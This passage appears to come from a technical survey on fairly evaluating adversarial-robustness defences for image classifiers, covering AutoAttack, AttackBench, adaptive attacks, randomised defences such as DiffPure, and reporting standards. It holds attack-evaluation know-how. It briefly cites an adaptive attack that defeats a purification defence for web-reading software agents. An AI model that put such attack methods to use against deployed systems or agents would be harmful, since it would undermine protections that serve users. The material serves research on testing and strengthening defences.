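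Ranking by area means choosing a range of ε instead of a single value. Scionis and colleagues themselves advise against relying on the area alone to choose between two defences, and recommend considering where along the curve robustness matters for the intended use. If one curve is higher across that whole range, the evaluator can rank the defences without an index. If the curves cross inside it, the evaluator can report the crossing point and the accuracies on either side.

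## Giving every defence an equally strong attack

Evaluators who agree on the norm, ε and which input to score may still disagree about which attack to run on each defence. One idea of fairness is to run the same attack on every defence, with the same settings and limit on computation. The other is to use the strongest known attack against each defence.

### The same attack, or the strongest for each

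The reasons for using a common attack are mostly practical. Anyone who has the model can repeat the result, and nobody can choose attack settings that favour their own defence. Researchers can also add a new defence to an existing ranking without weeks of work by a specialist.

The argument for using the strongest attack on each defence is that the lowest accuracy that any valid attack finds is the closest to the defence's true robust accuracy. If the same attack is better suited to one defence than to another, part of the gap between their scores comes from the attack rather than from a difference in robustness.

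Croce and Hein show how large that effect can be. They attacked each of the four CIFAR-10 models below using 100 steps of Auto-PGD on the usual cross-entropy loss, with ε = 8/255. The last column gives the models' accuracy under AutoAttack, which combines this attack with three others.

| Training method | Clean | Auto-PGD alone | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| New loss, no adversarial training | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% |
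| Adversarial interpolation | 90.3% | 71.4% | 36.5% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled data | 89.7% | 61.7% | 59.5% |
| Original adversarial training | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.0% |

Under the single attack, the first model had the highest accuracy of all 25 models tested at this ε, even though it has no robustness. The attack was identical for all four models, but its bound on robust accuracy was less than one percentage point too high for one model and at least 89 points too high for another.

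Using the strongest known attack also has a weakness, because researchers do not attack every defence equally hard. Ten groups may have attacked a well-known defence, while a new one has been attacked only by its authors. The new defence then has a looser bound than the old one, which makes it look better.

An evaluator can combine the two ideas by running a common attack on every defence, then looking for a stronger attack on each one and ranking the defences by the lowest accuracy found. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack only as the common attack, a minimum test for any new defence.

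### Why equal steps favour a defence that slows the attack

Suppose a picture is 6 levels from the nearest error and an attack moves 1 level per step. On an ordinary network the gradient always points towards that error, so the attack reaches it in 6 steps.

Suppose we add a component that leaves the network's answers unchanged but makes the gradient point the wrong way on a random 40% of the steps. Average progress falls to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 levels per step, so the attack needs about 30 steps on average. With T = 20, it fails about half the time. On a test set of such pictures, the ordinary network would score 0% and the modified one about 50%, although the nearest error is 6 levels away in both. With T = 200, both would score close to 0%.

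The same T is therefore a larger handicap for the attack on the second network. The evaluator has to check convergence separately for each defence to remove this handicap.

A low limit makes sense if it describes a real attacker, such as someone who pays for each call to an online service. The result then measures how well the defence resists that attacker, and may be much higher than the robust accuracy.

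### Counting queries

Steps are also a poor unit of cost, because attacks differ in how many passes through the model they make for each step. PGD makes two passes per step and one more to classify the last picture, so a run of T steps costs 2T + 1 queries. With R runs from different starting points at each of S perturbation sizes, the total is

Q = R × S × (2T + 1).

The table applies this formula in both directions. The middle column keeps T at 20, and the last column gives the largest T that fits within 2,000 queries.

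| Attack on one picture | Queries at T = 20 | Largest T within 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one run | 41 | 999 |
| PGD, five runs from different starts | 205 | 199 |
| Search over ten values of ε, one run at each | 410 | 99 |
| Search over ten values of ε, five runs at each | 2,050 | 19 |

A paper could describe all four attacks as "20-step PGD", although the last uses fifty times as many queries as the first. Comparing attacks at equal Q can also be unfair, because within 2,000 queries the last attack can take only 19 steps per run, which may be too few for any of its runs to converge.

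Other attacks need a different amount of computation per step. Cinà and colleagues found that some code for the minimum-norm attack FAB computes the gradients of two class scores separately, which takes two backward passes when one would be enough. An attack that uses no gradients makes only forward passes.

The number of queries is still only a rough guide to computing time. In the ℓ2 tests of Cinà and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD code made about 1,530 queries per picture and ran for 709 seconds. DDN, the minimum-norm attack described earlier, made more queries, nearly 2,000, but ran for only 278 seconds. However, the number of queries does not depend on the hardware, so other evaluators can reproduce it.

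### AttackBench: one query limit for a hundred implementations

AttackBench (Cinà et al., AAAI 2025) ranks attacks under a common query limit. It covers about 20 attacks in 102 implementations, counting each norm separately, with code from six public libraries and the attacks' original authors. It tests them on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, including one undefended model for each dataset.

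Every attack may use up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per picture. Cinà and colleagues enforce this limit without changing the attack's code by putting the model in a wrapper that counts the passes. Once the limit is reached, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but makes no more progress.

For attacks with a fixed ε, the benchmark uses a binary search like the one in the previous section. In ℓ∞, it starts at 1/255 and doubles ε after a failure or halves it after a success until it has an interval to narrow. It runs the attack ten times, and these runs share the 2,000 queries. PGD averaged 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes, or about 100 steps at each ε.

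#### The optimality measure

Cinà and colleagues score an attack by comparing its robustness curve with the best curve that all the attacks in the benchmark produce together, like the attack frontier in the previous section. The best curve reaches zero accuracy at some size ε₀. If ρ is the clean accuracy, the attack's optimality on that model is

(ρε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρε₀ − area under the best curve),

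with both areas running from 0 to ε₀. An attack that matches the best distance on every picture scores 100%, and one that breaks nothing within ε₀ scores 0%.

The five pictures from the previous section have best distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.0. With ρ equal to 1 and ε₀ equal to 1.0, the area under the best curve is the mean distance, 0.56. If another attack finds errors at 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.0 and fails on the last picture, that failure counts as 1.0 because the area stops at ε₀. The attack's area is then 0.64, so its optimality is (1 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.56), or 82%.

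The final ranking uses the average over models. Auto-PGD came first in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, with 97.6% for its targeted version and 97.5% for the ordinary one. DDN and Auto-PGD tied for first in ℓ2 with 92.9%. No attack reached 100% in any norm, so on some images even the best attacks missed errors that another attack found.

#### One attack, different code

Implementations of the same attack sometimes differed more from each other than unrelated attacks did. In the table, ART and AdvLib are two of the libraries, and BIM is the basic iterated sign step without a random start.

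| Attack | Target | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, ℓ1 | average over CIFAR-10 models | original code, 90.9% | ART, 25.6% |
| Auto-PGD, ℓ∞ | average over ImageNet models | AdvLib, 97.0% | original code, 39.1% |
| BIM, ℓ2 | one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model | Foolbox, 95.0% | ART, 0.7% |

Cinà and colleagues traced the first difference to the number of starting points. ART's code uses five by default and the original uses one, so ART's version used up its queries on the first few perturbation sizes and never tested the smaller ones. The extra restarts made this attack much weaker under a fixed Q, although restarts usually make an attack stronger.

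In the ImageNet comparison, the two versions maximised different losses. That may explain the gap, although Cinà and colleagues did not test it by changing only the loss.

Torchattacks' version of Auto-PGD failed in a way that was harder to notice. Given a batch of images, it ran one forward pass and no backward pass, so it could return only images that the model already got wrong. It did as well as the original implementation when it attacked one image at a time.

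The published tables nevertheless give the failed ℓ2 run an optimality of 66% on the undefended CIFAR-10 model, where it broke only 5% of the pictures. By the definition above, the run should score zero. The scores of attacks that mostly failed are therefore less trustworthy than those at the top of the ranking.

#### One attack, different defences

The strength of an attack can vary widely between models, even with the same code and query limit. In ℓ∞, AdvLib's version of FAB had an optimality of 96.6% on a CIFAR-10 model trained for provable robustness and 98.4% on an adversarially trained one. On the k-winners-take-all network, whose loss changes abruptly between nearby images, its optimality was 0.6%. An evaluator who used only this attack would get nearly exact distances for the first two models and almost useless ones for the third.

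### AutoAttack: four attacks with fixed settings

AutoAttack reduces this risk by combining attacks that tend to fail on different models. Nobody has to choose any settings for a new defence. For models without randomness, the four attacks are:

| Attack | How it searches | Length | Queries per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | raises the cross-entropy loss | 100 steps | about 200 |
| Targeted Auto-PGD | moves towards one wrong class at a time | 100 steps for each of 9 classes | about 1,800 |
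| Targeted FAB | looks for the nearest error in each wrong class | 100 steps for each of 9 classes | at least 1,800 |
| Square Attack | tries random square-shaped changes, without gradients | 5,000 forward passes | 5,000 |

The targeted Auto-PGD runs use a loss that stays the same when every score is multiplied by the same positive number. The untargeted form of this loss subtracts the highest score among the other classes from the score of the true class, divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall, and reverses the sign. If the three highest scores are 5 for frog, 3 for deer and 1 for truck, the loss for a picture of a frog is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves it at −0.5. The targeted form uses the score of a chosen wrong class instead of the highest score among the other classes, and slightly changes the divisor.

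#### The adaptive step size

A fixed step size can favour one defence over another. When Croce and Hein ran PGD with steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, the best step size differed from model to model. Auto-PGD removes this choice by halving the step size when progress stalls, as described earlier.

In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. To keep its step size, the attack must have raised the loss on at least 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint. At the first checkpoint, that means at least 17 of the 22 steps. Each time the attack halves its step size, it returns to the picture with the highest loss so far and searches more closely around it.

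Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, giving every attack the same number of steps and restarts. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy more than the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the exceptions were defences with gradient masking, where steps of 2ε worked best, probably because such large steps amount to a partly random search.

#### Passing on only the unbroken pictures

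Each attack in AutoAttack receives only the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break. For a deterministic model, this early stopping between attacks does not change the accuracy, because a picture counts as broken once any of the four attacks succeeds.

This per-picture rule can give a lower accuracy than any single attack. On the k-winners-take-all network, the four attacks run separately gave accuracies of 40.0%, 32.3%, 79.3% and 20.4%. Together they gave 18.5%, because another attack succeeded on some of the pictures where Square Attack had failed. FAB's 79.3% equals the clean accuracy, so FAB never succeeded, which agrees with its near-zero score for this network in AttackBench.

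Passing only the surviving pictures to the next attack saves the most work on weak defences. On the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 pictures, AutoAttack needs about 53 million queries for the model trained with extra unlabelled data, mostly because nearly 6,000 pictures reach Square Attack. It needs about 18 million for the model trained with the new loss, because the targeted Auto-PGD runs break every remaining picture. These counts assume that every run goes its full length and that each FAB step takes two queries. The skipped queries could not have lowered the weaker defence's score, because they would have gone to pictures that were already broken.

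The rule preserves the count of broken pictures but not always the smallest perturbation that breaks each one, since a later attack might have found a smaller perturbation for a picture that had already been dropped.

#### How far AutoAttack can be trusted

AutoAttack can match much longer attacks on adversarially trained models. One paper reported 52.81% after running a variant of PGD for 200 steps with 180 restarts, or about 72,000 queries per picture. AutoAttack reached 52.84% with about 8,800 queries per picture.

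AutoAttack's limits matter more on unusual defences. Croce and Hein attacked the k-winners-take-all network again with Square Attack alone, using 10,000 queries and ten restarts on 500 pictures. Accuracy fell to 8.0%, compared with 18.5% under AutoAttack.

The public ranking RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. The ranking's original rules exclude models whose gradients are mostly zero, models whose answers vary between passes, and models that run an optimisation loop to classify a picture. Each of these properties can make AutoAttack fail without making the model robust. If an outside attack lowers a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the ranking reports the lower figure.

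Scores in such a ranking go out of date quickly. In Croce and Hein's first round of tests in 2020, the top CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 had been trained with extra unlabelled data and scored 59.5%.

### Old attacks and adaptive attacks

A fixed set of attacks becomes less informative once designers can build a defence to withstand those particular attacks. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) illustrates this with a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. An attacker breaks it by moving the letters back 13 places. Changing the shift to 14 defeats that attack, but the new cipher is no more secure, because the attacker can simply move the letters back 14 places instead.

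In the same way, a defence can make one attack fail without removing the adversarial examples. Carlini therefore asks evaluators to finalise every detail of a defence and then design an adaptive attack, one aimed at that specific defence. By his account, well over half of the more than 200 defence papers then online already presented defences that withstood attacks not designed for them, so another such defence adds little.

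Suppose a new defence A scores 90% under existing attacks and an older defence B scores 10% under an attack designed for it. The 80-point gap does not show that A is better, because B may also have scored 90% before anyone designed an attack for it. Carlini likens this kind of comparison to ranking two networks by their accuracies on different datasets, and in 2018 he called it the most common kind in the literature.

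The evaluator could run the same existing attacks on both defences. This treats them the same way, but both scores may be far too high. A better comparison needs an adaptive attack on A as well. Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and the re-test that lowered an ensemble defence's score from 48% to 0% needed a different kind of attack for the last few percentage points. When an adaptive attack fails, the evaluator still has to find out whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak.

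### Planting an adversarial example

One way to find out is to run the attack on a model that certainly has an adversarial example for every test picture. In 2022, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed such a check, which they call the binarization test. For each picture, it works as follows:

1. Draw random pictures from well inside the permitted region around the original, and others at distance exactly ε from it.
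2. Run them all through the defended network up to its last layer, and record that layer's inputs.
3. Train a new last layer with two answers, "inside" for the original and the inner pictures and "edge" for the others. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this picture.
4. Attack the new two-class model, starting from the original picture, with the attack and settings from the evaluation.

The attack succeeds if it finds a permitted picture that the model labels "edge". At least one must exist, because the edge pictures from step 1 are all permitted and the model labels them all "edge". Any failure is therefore due to the attack. The test score is the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

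They also run a control that draws about as many random pictures from the permitted region as the attack makes queries. If random sampling succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy to show anything. More inner pictures in step 1 make the test harder, and more edge pictures make it easier. They recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. If no version gives this result, the attack fails the test.

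#### What the test found

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

One of these two defences had a reported accuracy of 60.15%, but the attack behind that figure scored 0.04 on the test, missing 96% of the planted errors. This happened because a mistake in the code left some of the network's normalisation layers changing during the attack. Fixing these layers and raising T from 20 to 75 brought the test score to 1.0 and cut the defence's accuracy to about 1%.

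The other defence uses a detector that rejects suspicious pictures. The original attack ignored the detector. It scored 0.26 on a version of the test with planted errors that escape the detector, and 0.63 on a version with planted errors that trigger it. A new attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99, and accuracy fell from 99% to below 12%.

The test can also show which of several attacks suits a defence. One of the 13 defences had an accuracy of 32.3% under the original PGD attack, 8.2% under Auto-PGD and 0.7% under FAB. As Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder, the success rates of PGD and Auto-PGD fell, while FAB's stayed at 100%.

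#### Passing is not proof

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to move each picture away from its predicted label instead of its true label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test could not detect this flaw because its two-class model always labels the original picture correctly. In the other, random sampling succeeded on more than 75% of the pictures, so the test was too easy.

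The measured accuracy can be close to correct even when an attack fails the test. Four of the improved attacks broke their defences but still scored below 0.95, which suggests that even stronger attacks exist.

To compare defences A and B, the evaluator should run the test on each, using the attack that produced its robustness score. If the attack on B passes and the attack on A fails, A's lead over B is not yet evidence of greater robustness. If both pass, the evaluator should ignore their exact test scores, because the difficulty is tuned for each defence and 0.97 on one may be harder to reach than 1.00 on the other.

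## Testing defences that use randomness

Some defences draw new random numbers every time they classify a picture, to add noise to the pixels, transform the picture or disturb the network's internal values. Any-iterate scoring is unreliable for them, because a single wrong answer may be due to chance.

### Errors without an attack

Suppose a defence classifies an unchanged picture correctly with probability 95% on each call, and the calls are independent. The chance that 100 calls are all correct is 0.95 to the power 100, or about 0.6%, so the chance of at least one error is about 99.4%. An attack that takes up to 100 steps and stops at the first error makes up to about 100 calls, so it would count almost every such picture as broken even if it never changed a pixel.

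| Chance of a correct answer per call | At least one error in 10 calls | At least one error in 100 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% |

The effect is large in at least one well-known defence. DiffPure adds noise to a picture, removes it with a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noise into pictures step by step), and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran the defence ten times on each of 512 unchanged CIFAR-10 pictures. The answers were correct 90.98% of the time, but only 76.56% of the pictures were classified correctly all ten times. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the figures were 53.18% and 26.52%.

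If every CIFAR-10 picture had the same 9% chance of an error, only about 39% would have been classified correctly on all ten calls. The errors must have fallen mostly on a minority of difficult pictures. An evaluator therefore can't calculate the share of pictures classified correctly on every call from the average accuracy, and has to record the result of every call for each picture.

A simple control is to run the whole evaluation with the step size set to zero and no random start. The inputs then stay unchanged, so any accuracy that the defence loses between the first call and the last comes from calling it repeatedly.

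Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, studied an attacker who only resubmits the same input. They tested randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common answer. For each CIFAR-10 test picture, they classified 100,000 noisy copies and grouped the answers into votes of different sizes. They compared this defence with a version that reuses the same noise on every call. The random version's accuracy fell as the number of tries grew, and eventually dropped below the fixed version's, even with the 100 copies per vote that the original defence used.

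If a defence that draws fresh noise for each query classifies a picture correctly with probability p, it is right on N queries in a row with probability pᴺ. A version that draws its noise once and keeps it is right on all N queries with probability p. Since pᴺ is never larger than p, the random version can't do better on average over the choice of noise. It can do better on a particular picture, because a fixed version with an unlucky draw is wrong every time.

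### Four ways to count

Let e be the probability that the defence misclassifies a given perturbed picture on a fresh call. The evaluator can turn e into a score in several ways, which suit different attackers.

| What the evaluator counts | Chance that the picture survives | Attacker it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Error on one fresh call | 1 − e, observed as right or wrong | has one try |
| Average error over many fresh calls | 1 − e, estimated more precisely | has one try |
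| Error of a majority vote | near 1 or 0 for a large vote, unless the top classes are close | faces a system that itself votes |
| Any error within k fresh calls | (1 − e)ᵏ | may submit the same input k times |

All four agree for a deterministic model. For a random one they can disagree about which defence is better. Suppose defence A misclassifies every picture on 10% of calls, while defence B always misclassifies one picture in ten and never the others:

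| | Average over calls | Large majority vote | All of 10 calls correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 90% | 100% | 35% |
| Defence B | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The right value of k depends on the system. Wang and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition lock that allows five attempts, and use k = 10 in their own tests. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) point out in *DiffBreak* that a sender of spam or phishing messages can often retry without limit. Against such an attacker, the defence eventually fails on any picture with e above zero.

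They also call it statistically invalid to judge an attack from a single call to the defence on the attack's final picture. This is true for any one picture, and when the attacker can resubmit. It is too strong a criticism of the average over a test set, because one fresh call on each of 10,000 pictures estimates the accuracy against a single try with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. With only a few hundred pictures, calling the defence several times per picture is worthwhile.

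To estimate the k-call figure, the evaluator needs at least k calls per picture. Wang and colleagues show that if n of N recorded calls were errors, the best unbiased estimate of the chance of surviving k calls is

C(N − n, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is just the share of all possible groups of k recorded calls that contain no error. With two errors in ten calls and k = 5, it gives 56/252, or 22%. Putting the observed error rate of 20% straight into (1 − e)⁵ gives 33%, and that shortcut overstates survival on average.

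### Averaging gradients over the randomness

Randomness also makes the search itself harder, because the gradient changes from one call to the next. Evaluators therefore average it over several draws of the random numbers at each step:

g = (1/N) Σⱼ ∇L(x, y; rⱼ),

where r₁ to r_N are the draws. The usual name for this is expectation over transformation, or EOT. The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of N, so 100 draws cut it to a tenth, at 100 times the cost in queries. Kassis and colleagues report that earlier evaluations of purification used few draws because standard attack code ran them one after another. Their own code runs them in parallel and uses up to 128 per step on CIFAR-10.

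Averaging over more draws does not help if their gradients point in opposite directions. Suppose half the draws lead to an error only when a pixel's value increases, and the other half only when it decreases. The average gradient is close to zero and the attack stays where it is, although changing the pixel either way would cause an error on half of the calls. Wang and colleagues call this the gradient dilemma. Their attack gives more weight to draws that seem to share a weakness. At ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, it lowered DiffPure's average accuracy to 42.54%, compared with 52.73% for PGD with plain averaging.

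### Scoring the candidate again

An attack on a random defence tries many pictures and keeps one that looked bad for the defence. Part of the reason it looked bad may be luck, so the evaluator has to test it again:

1. Run the attack and choose one candidate for each test picture.
2. Freeze the candidate, and check that it lies within ε.
3. Call the defence on it k more times, with random numbers that played no part in the choice.
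4. Score only these new calls, by the measure chosen beforehand.

If the attack has no effect on the defence that is right 95% of the time, stopping at the first error within 100 calls gives a measured accuracy of 0.6%. One fresh call on each selected picture gives about 95%, which is correct.

Using several calls per step reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If every picture has a true error rate of 5%, and the evaluator makes ten calls at each of 100 steps and keeps the picture with the most errors, there is a 69% chance that this picture will have an apparent error rate of 30% or more.

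In the DiffHammer evaluation, Wang and colleagues score every step with new random draws, which keeps the scoring separate from the gradient that produced the picture. But their procedure, as written, returns the lowest score over all steps. If the code takes that minimum separately for each picture, the ten-call figure may include errors from up to 1,500 calls over 150 steps. Ten more calls on the selected picture would show how much of the drop is real.

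*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), a study of defences for software agents that read web pages, averages gradients over two draws per step and scores the results on fresh noise. On 60 web-shop pages, the accuracy of one lightweight defence that uses random noise fell from 39.6% to 12.1% once the attack took the defence into account. With so few pages, the 95% intervals are wide (28% to 51% before, 5% to 20% after), but they do not overlap.

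### Holding the noise fixed

Another way to avoid counting lucky results is to make the defence deterministic during the test. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2023) did this for a defence that adds noise to a network's internal features, classifies 100 noisy versions and takes a vote. The defence can also reject a picture if the winning class gets fewer than 33 of the 100 votes.

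Addepalli and colleagues noticed that a series of attacks on one picture would lower accuracy even without finding anything, since a clean picture evaluated often enough will eventually be rejected. They therefore drew a set of noise vectors and kept it fixed in every evaluation that ran several attacks on the same picture. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy without rejection was as follows:

| Attack | Accuracy |
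|---|---|
| 100 steps | 54.61% |
| 1,000 steps | 54.55% |
| 100 steps, 10 restarts | 54.57% |

When the noise is fixed, every successful attack can be repeated, so any-iterate scoring is valid again. The near-constant accuracy is therefore evidence about the attack's search rather than the effect of repeated draws. In a separate test, averaging gradients over 100 draws also didn't strengthen the attack. Accuracy was 54.6% with averaging and 54.0% without.

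A test with fixed noise measures the defence only with that noise. A deployed version that draws new noise could fail on other pictures, and a picture that defeats one set of noise vectors may not defeat the next. An evaluator can repeat the test with several sets and then score the resulting pictures with fresh noise. The developers could also deploy the fixed set, as Addepalli and colleagues mention, so that the test matches the deployed system.

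Lucas and colleagues used the same idea to test whether randomness contributes to robustness. For randomized smoothing, the fixed and random versions had almost the same accuracy under PGD once each vote used about five noisy copies. For DiffPure, however, accuracy under Auto-PGD was 67% with one fixed random seed, 83% when the defence alternated between two, and 88% in the original random form. Rotating through three seeds was enough to reach 88%.

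They conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising. Some gap between the fixed-noise and random versions would remain even under perfect attacks, because an attacker who knows the noise can tailor the picture to it, whereas a picture attacking the random version has to work against many draws. But three seeds give only a few draws, so it is more likely that changing the seed between steps misdirected the attack, and that the 88% figure is weak evidence about the defence. Fixing the noise does invalidate randomized smoothing's proof of robustness, which assumes fresh random noise.

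### A rebound without randomness

Accuracy can rise again as an attack gets longer for reasons other than randomness. In *An Adaptive View of Adversarial Robustness from Test-time Smoothing Defense*, Tang, Fan and Yezzi (2019) passed attacked ImageNet pictures through smoothing filters before classifying them. As the number of PGD steps rose from 1 to 100, accuracy fell and then recovered, whereas without a filter it fell and stayed low.

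The filters are deterministic, so repeated calls cannot explain the curve. Tang and colleagues made the adversarial examples against the network without the filter, and the longer runs may have produced changes that fooled this network more strongly but that the filter removed more easily. (A bump at 50 steps has a duller cause, since they switched there to a subset of 5,000 pictures to save time.)

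Their curve shows accuracy on the final picture of each run. Any-iterate scoring, with the filter in place at every step and the same test pictures throughout, would have given a curve that falls and never rises. Stopping at the filtered classifier's first error would have given the same accuracy. Stopping at the *unfiltered* network's first error would have ended most runs after a few steps, with pictures just past the decision boundary, and the filter might have repaired many of those pictures. The defence uses no randomness, so scoring the pictures again would have given the same results.

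### Diffusion-based purification, tested again

DiffPure and similar defences combine both difficulties. Their answers vary, and computing an exact gradient means working back through a long chain of denoising steps, which takes a great deal of memory. Later evaluations of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 improved the gradient first and the counting afterwards:

| Evaluation | Main change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
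| Original, 2022 | approximate gradients | 70.64% |
| *DiffAttack* (2023) | extra loss on the intermediate pictures | 46.88% |
| *ADBM* (2024) | full gradients, many averaged draws | 45.83% |
| Wang and colleagues | weighted draws, average of ten calls | 42.54% |
| Wang and colleagues | same attack, all ten calls correct | 22.66% |

The studies may differ in their classifiers and test pictures, so gaps of a few points mean little. The first large drop, about 24 points, came from better attacks, and the second, about 20 points, came when Wang and colleagues changed the counting rule but kept the same attack. Comparing the original 70.64% with the final 22.66% would mean comparing an attacker who gets one try with an attacker who gets ten.

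The choice of measure also affects how the defences rank. GDMP, a method related to DiffPure, uses the input picture to guide the denoising. Under the same attack, its average accuracy was 41.64%, slightly below DiffPure's, but it classified 27.54% of pictures correctly on all ten calls, about 5 points more than DiffPure. With 512 pictures, the difference in average accuracy is well within chance, and the 5-point difference is only suggestive.

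DiffPure appears to have made one adversarially trained classifier less robust. The classifier alone is deterministic, and its robust accuracy was 60.0% whether the attacker tried once or ten times. With DiffPure in front of it, the lowest average accuracy that Wang and colleagues found was 51.75%, and the lowest ten-call accuracy was 35.15%.

Code meant to compute exact gradients can still compute wrong ones. Kassis and colleagues found faults in all the earlier implementations they examined, including rounding that made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. After fixing these faults and scoring several purifications per picture, they report robustness below 17.19%. They also tested a majority vote over several purified copies, which kept part of the robustness against norm-bounded attacks. A vote helps against resubmission because it makes the answer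 vary less, but each extra copy requires another purification.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also finds that DiffPure and GDMP are weaker than first claimed when attacks use exact gradients, and doubts that AutoAttack's version for random models is reliable for testing these defences. Evaluators have not settled on one protocol. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the treatment of randomness as still under debate. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) combines exact gradients with a separate validation step for the randomness.

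The amount of computation needed is part of the reason. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports using about 2,000 GPU-hours for one limited experiment against a purifier. It also notes that the defence could misclassify pictures on one call that it had classified correctly on another, which is the no-attack error described at the start of this section.

### Counting over sampled answers

Language models usually sample their answers, so the same prompt can produce an acceptable answer on one try and an unacceptable one on the next. If a model fails on 1% of its answers to every prompt, a test with one answer per prompt gives a failure rate of 1%. With 100 answers per prompt, and a prompt counted as failed if any answer is bad, the rate is about 63%. Both figures are correct, but failure rates can be compared only if the number of answers per prompt is stated and is the same in both tests.

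The estimate from recorded calls also applies here. If one of 20 recorded answers is a failure, the chance that five of them drawn at random are all acceptable is C(19, 5)/C(20, 5), or 75%. Programming benchmarks use the same ratio to calculate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes its tests, but they count successes instead of failures.

Repeated sampling also gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. If an automatic grader wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers, independently each time, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 acceptable answers. Grading a flagged answer again, preferably by another method, tests whether the failure was real, while sampling the prompt again estimates how often the failure happens. When one bad answer is enough to do harm, a real failure counts even if the next hundred answers are fine.

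## What a comparison must report, shown on one published defence

Most of the choices described so far can change a defence's measured accuracy by several percentage points, and some by fifty or more. Someone who reads only "50% under PGD" cannot repeat the test or run a matching one on another defence.

### The reporting list

| Item | What to state | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Norm and input scale | the norm, and whether pixel values run from 0 to 255, from 0 to 1, or on a normalised scale | treating changes of different real size as equal |
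| ε | the largest change allowed to any picture, and how the code checked it | mistaking an average for a cap, or counting pictures outside the box |
| α | the step size at each ε, and any schedule | an attack that can't reach the limit, or steps over the errors |
| T | the largest number of steps per run | stopping before the attack has converged |
| Start and restarts | clean or random start, and the number of runs | missing errors that only some starting points lead to |
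| Loss | the formula, and how the attack picks any target class | a gradient of zero on an over-confident model |
| Stopping rule | all T steps, first error, proven cycle or no progress | comparing perturbation sizes from full and shortened runs |
| Scoring rule | last input, any input, or fresh calls to a random defence | losing successes, or counting lucky ones |
| Clean errors and failures | how each enters the accuracy and any average size | accuracy that rises under attack, or averages over successes only |
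| Queries used | the maximum and the mean per picture | mistaking a cheap attack for a strong defence |
| Adaptive steps | what the evaluator changed for each defence, including attempts that failed | ranking a well-studied defence below one that nobody has tried to break |
| Test inputs | how many, and which | differences due to chance or to easier pictures |
| Curves over ε and T | accuracy at several values of each | a ranking that holds at only one setting |
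| Per-image results | for each picture, which attacks broke it and at what size | being unable to combine attacks or compare defences picture by picture |

Many of these items come from advice that Carlini published in 2018 and later replaced with the longer *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

The input scale on which ε is applied can change the real ε by a factor of four. Many networks subtract the average pixel value and divide by the standard deviation before the first layer. For CIFAR-10, that standard deviation is about 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1. If an evaluator applies ε = 8/255 after this step, the attack can change each original pixel value by only about 2/255, and the measured accuracy is far too high.

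Carlini also gives checks that a reader can often apply to the printed figures without access to the model. An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step. Allowing larger changes should never raise accuracy, and with no limit on the change, every attack should succeed. An attack with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without it. If a result breaks one of these rules, the attack is probably at fault.

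### A low-rank defence under two protocols

The low-rank regulariser of Sanyal and colleagues is a useful example because they tested it in two ways and got different results. During training, the method adds a penalty that is small only if a chosen layer's outputs, over the whole dataset, lie close to a flat space of few dimensions. A second term keeps those outputs from shrinking to zero. The branch that computes the penalty is not used for prediction, and training uses only clean images.

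The one-layer version applies the penalty just before the network's final layer. The two-layer version also applies it before the last of the network's four blocks. Sanyal and colleagues compared both with an undefended network and measured noise as

ρ = ‖x′ − x‖₂ / ‖x‖₂,

averaged over the pictures. A value of 0.1 means that the change is a tenth as long as the picture itself.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
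|---|---|---|
| The attack ends | after a set number of steps | at the first misclassification |
| Error rate at which they compared noise | 50% | over 99% |
| Noise that defended networks needed, relative to the undefended one | about 2 times | 4 to 11 times, by the paper's claim |

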